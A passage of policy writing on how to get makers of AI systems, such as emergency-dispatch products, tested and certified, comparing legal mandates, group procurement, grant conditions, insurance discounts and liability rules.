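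A legal requirement is the most reliable way to get makers to submit their systems for testing, because it also applies to those that expect to fail. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that act in the physical world, such as delivery robots. But a law passed before test methods and laboratories exist would either block products for no good reason or lead to certificates based on paperwork rather than tests.

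Buyers can start requiring tests sooner. An ambulance service can refuse to buy a dispatch product whose stopping time has not been measured, and reserve the right to test the stop in its own control room. One small service has little influence over a supplier, but several buying together could make the certificate a condition of the contract. They would also have to budget for the exercises.

Grants work in a similar way for services that depend on national money. The P25 programme suggests two rules for them. The tests should exist before a grant requires passing them, or agencies will again pay extra for untested claims. The grant should also cover staff time for the exercises as well as the software, since a service that can't release its dispatchers for a shift will look for a waiver. Waivers are reasonable for an old system that a service is replacing, but they should expire.

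Insurance discounts are a less certain way to pay for the tests. If the yearly tests cost $50,000 and certification takes 10% off the premium, the premium must be at least $500,000 for the discount to cover them. An insurer also needs evidence that certified products cause smaller losses, which it can't have until many products have been tested. Insurers could begin by asking for the raw results, such as the longest time a system took to stop, and using them to set premiums.

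Liability affects even companies that receive no grants or public contracts. A court could treat a current certificate as evidence of reasonable care, as California's SB 813 does with audits that follow a recognised standard. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a maker that learned of a fault after the test would have less reason to repair it. The certificate should also help the injured person. If records show that a ranking certified to disappear within five seconds took forty, the maker should have to explain the difference.
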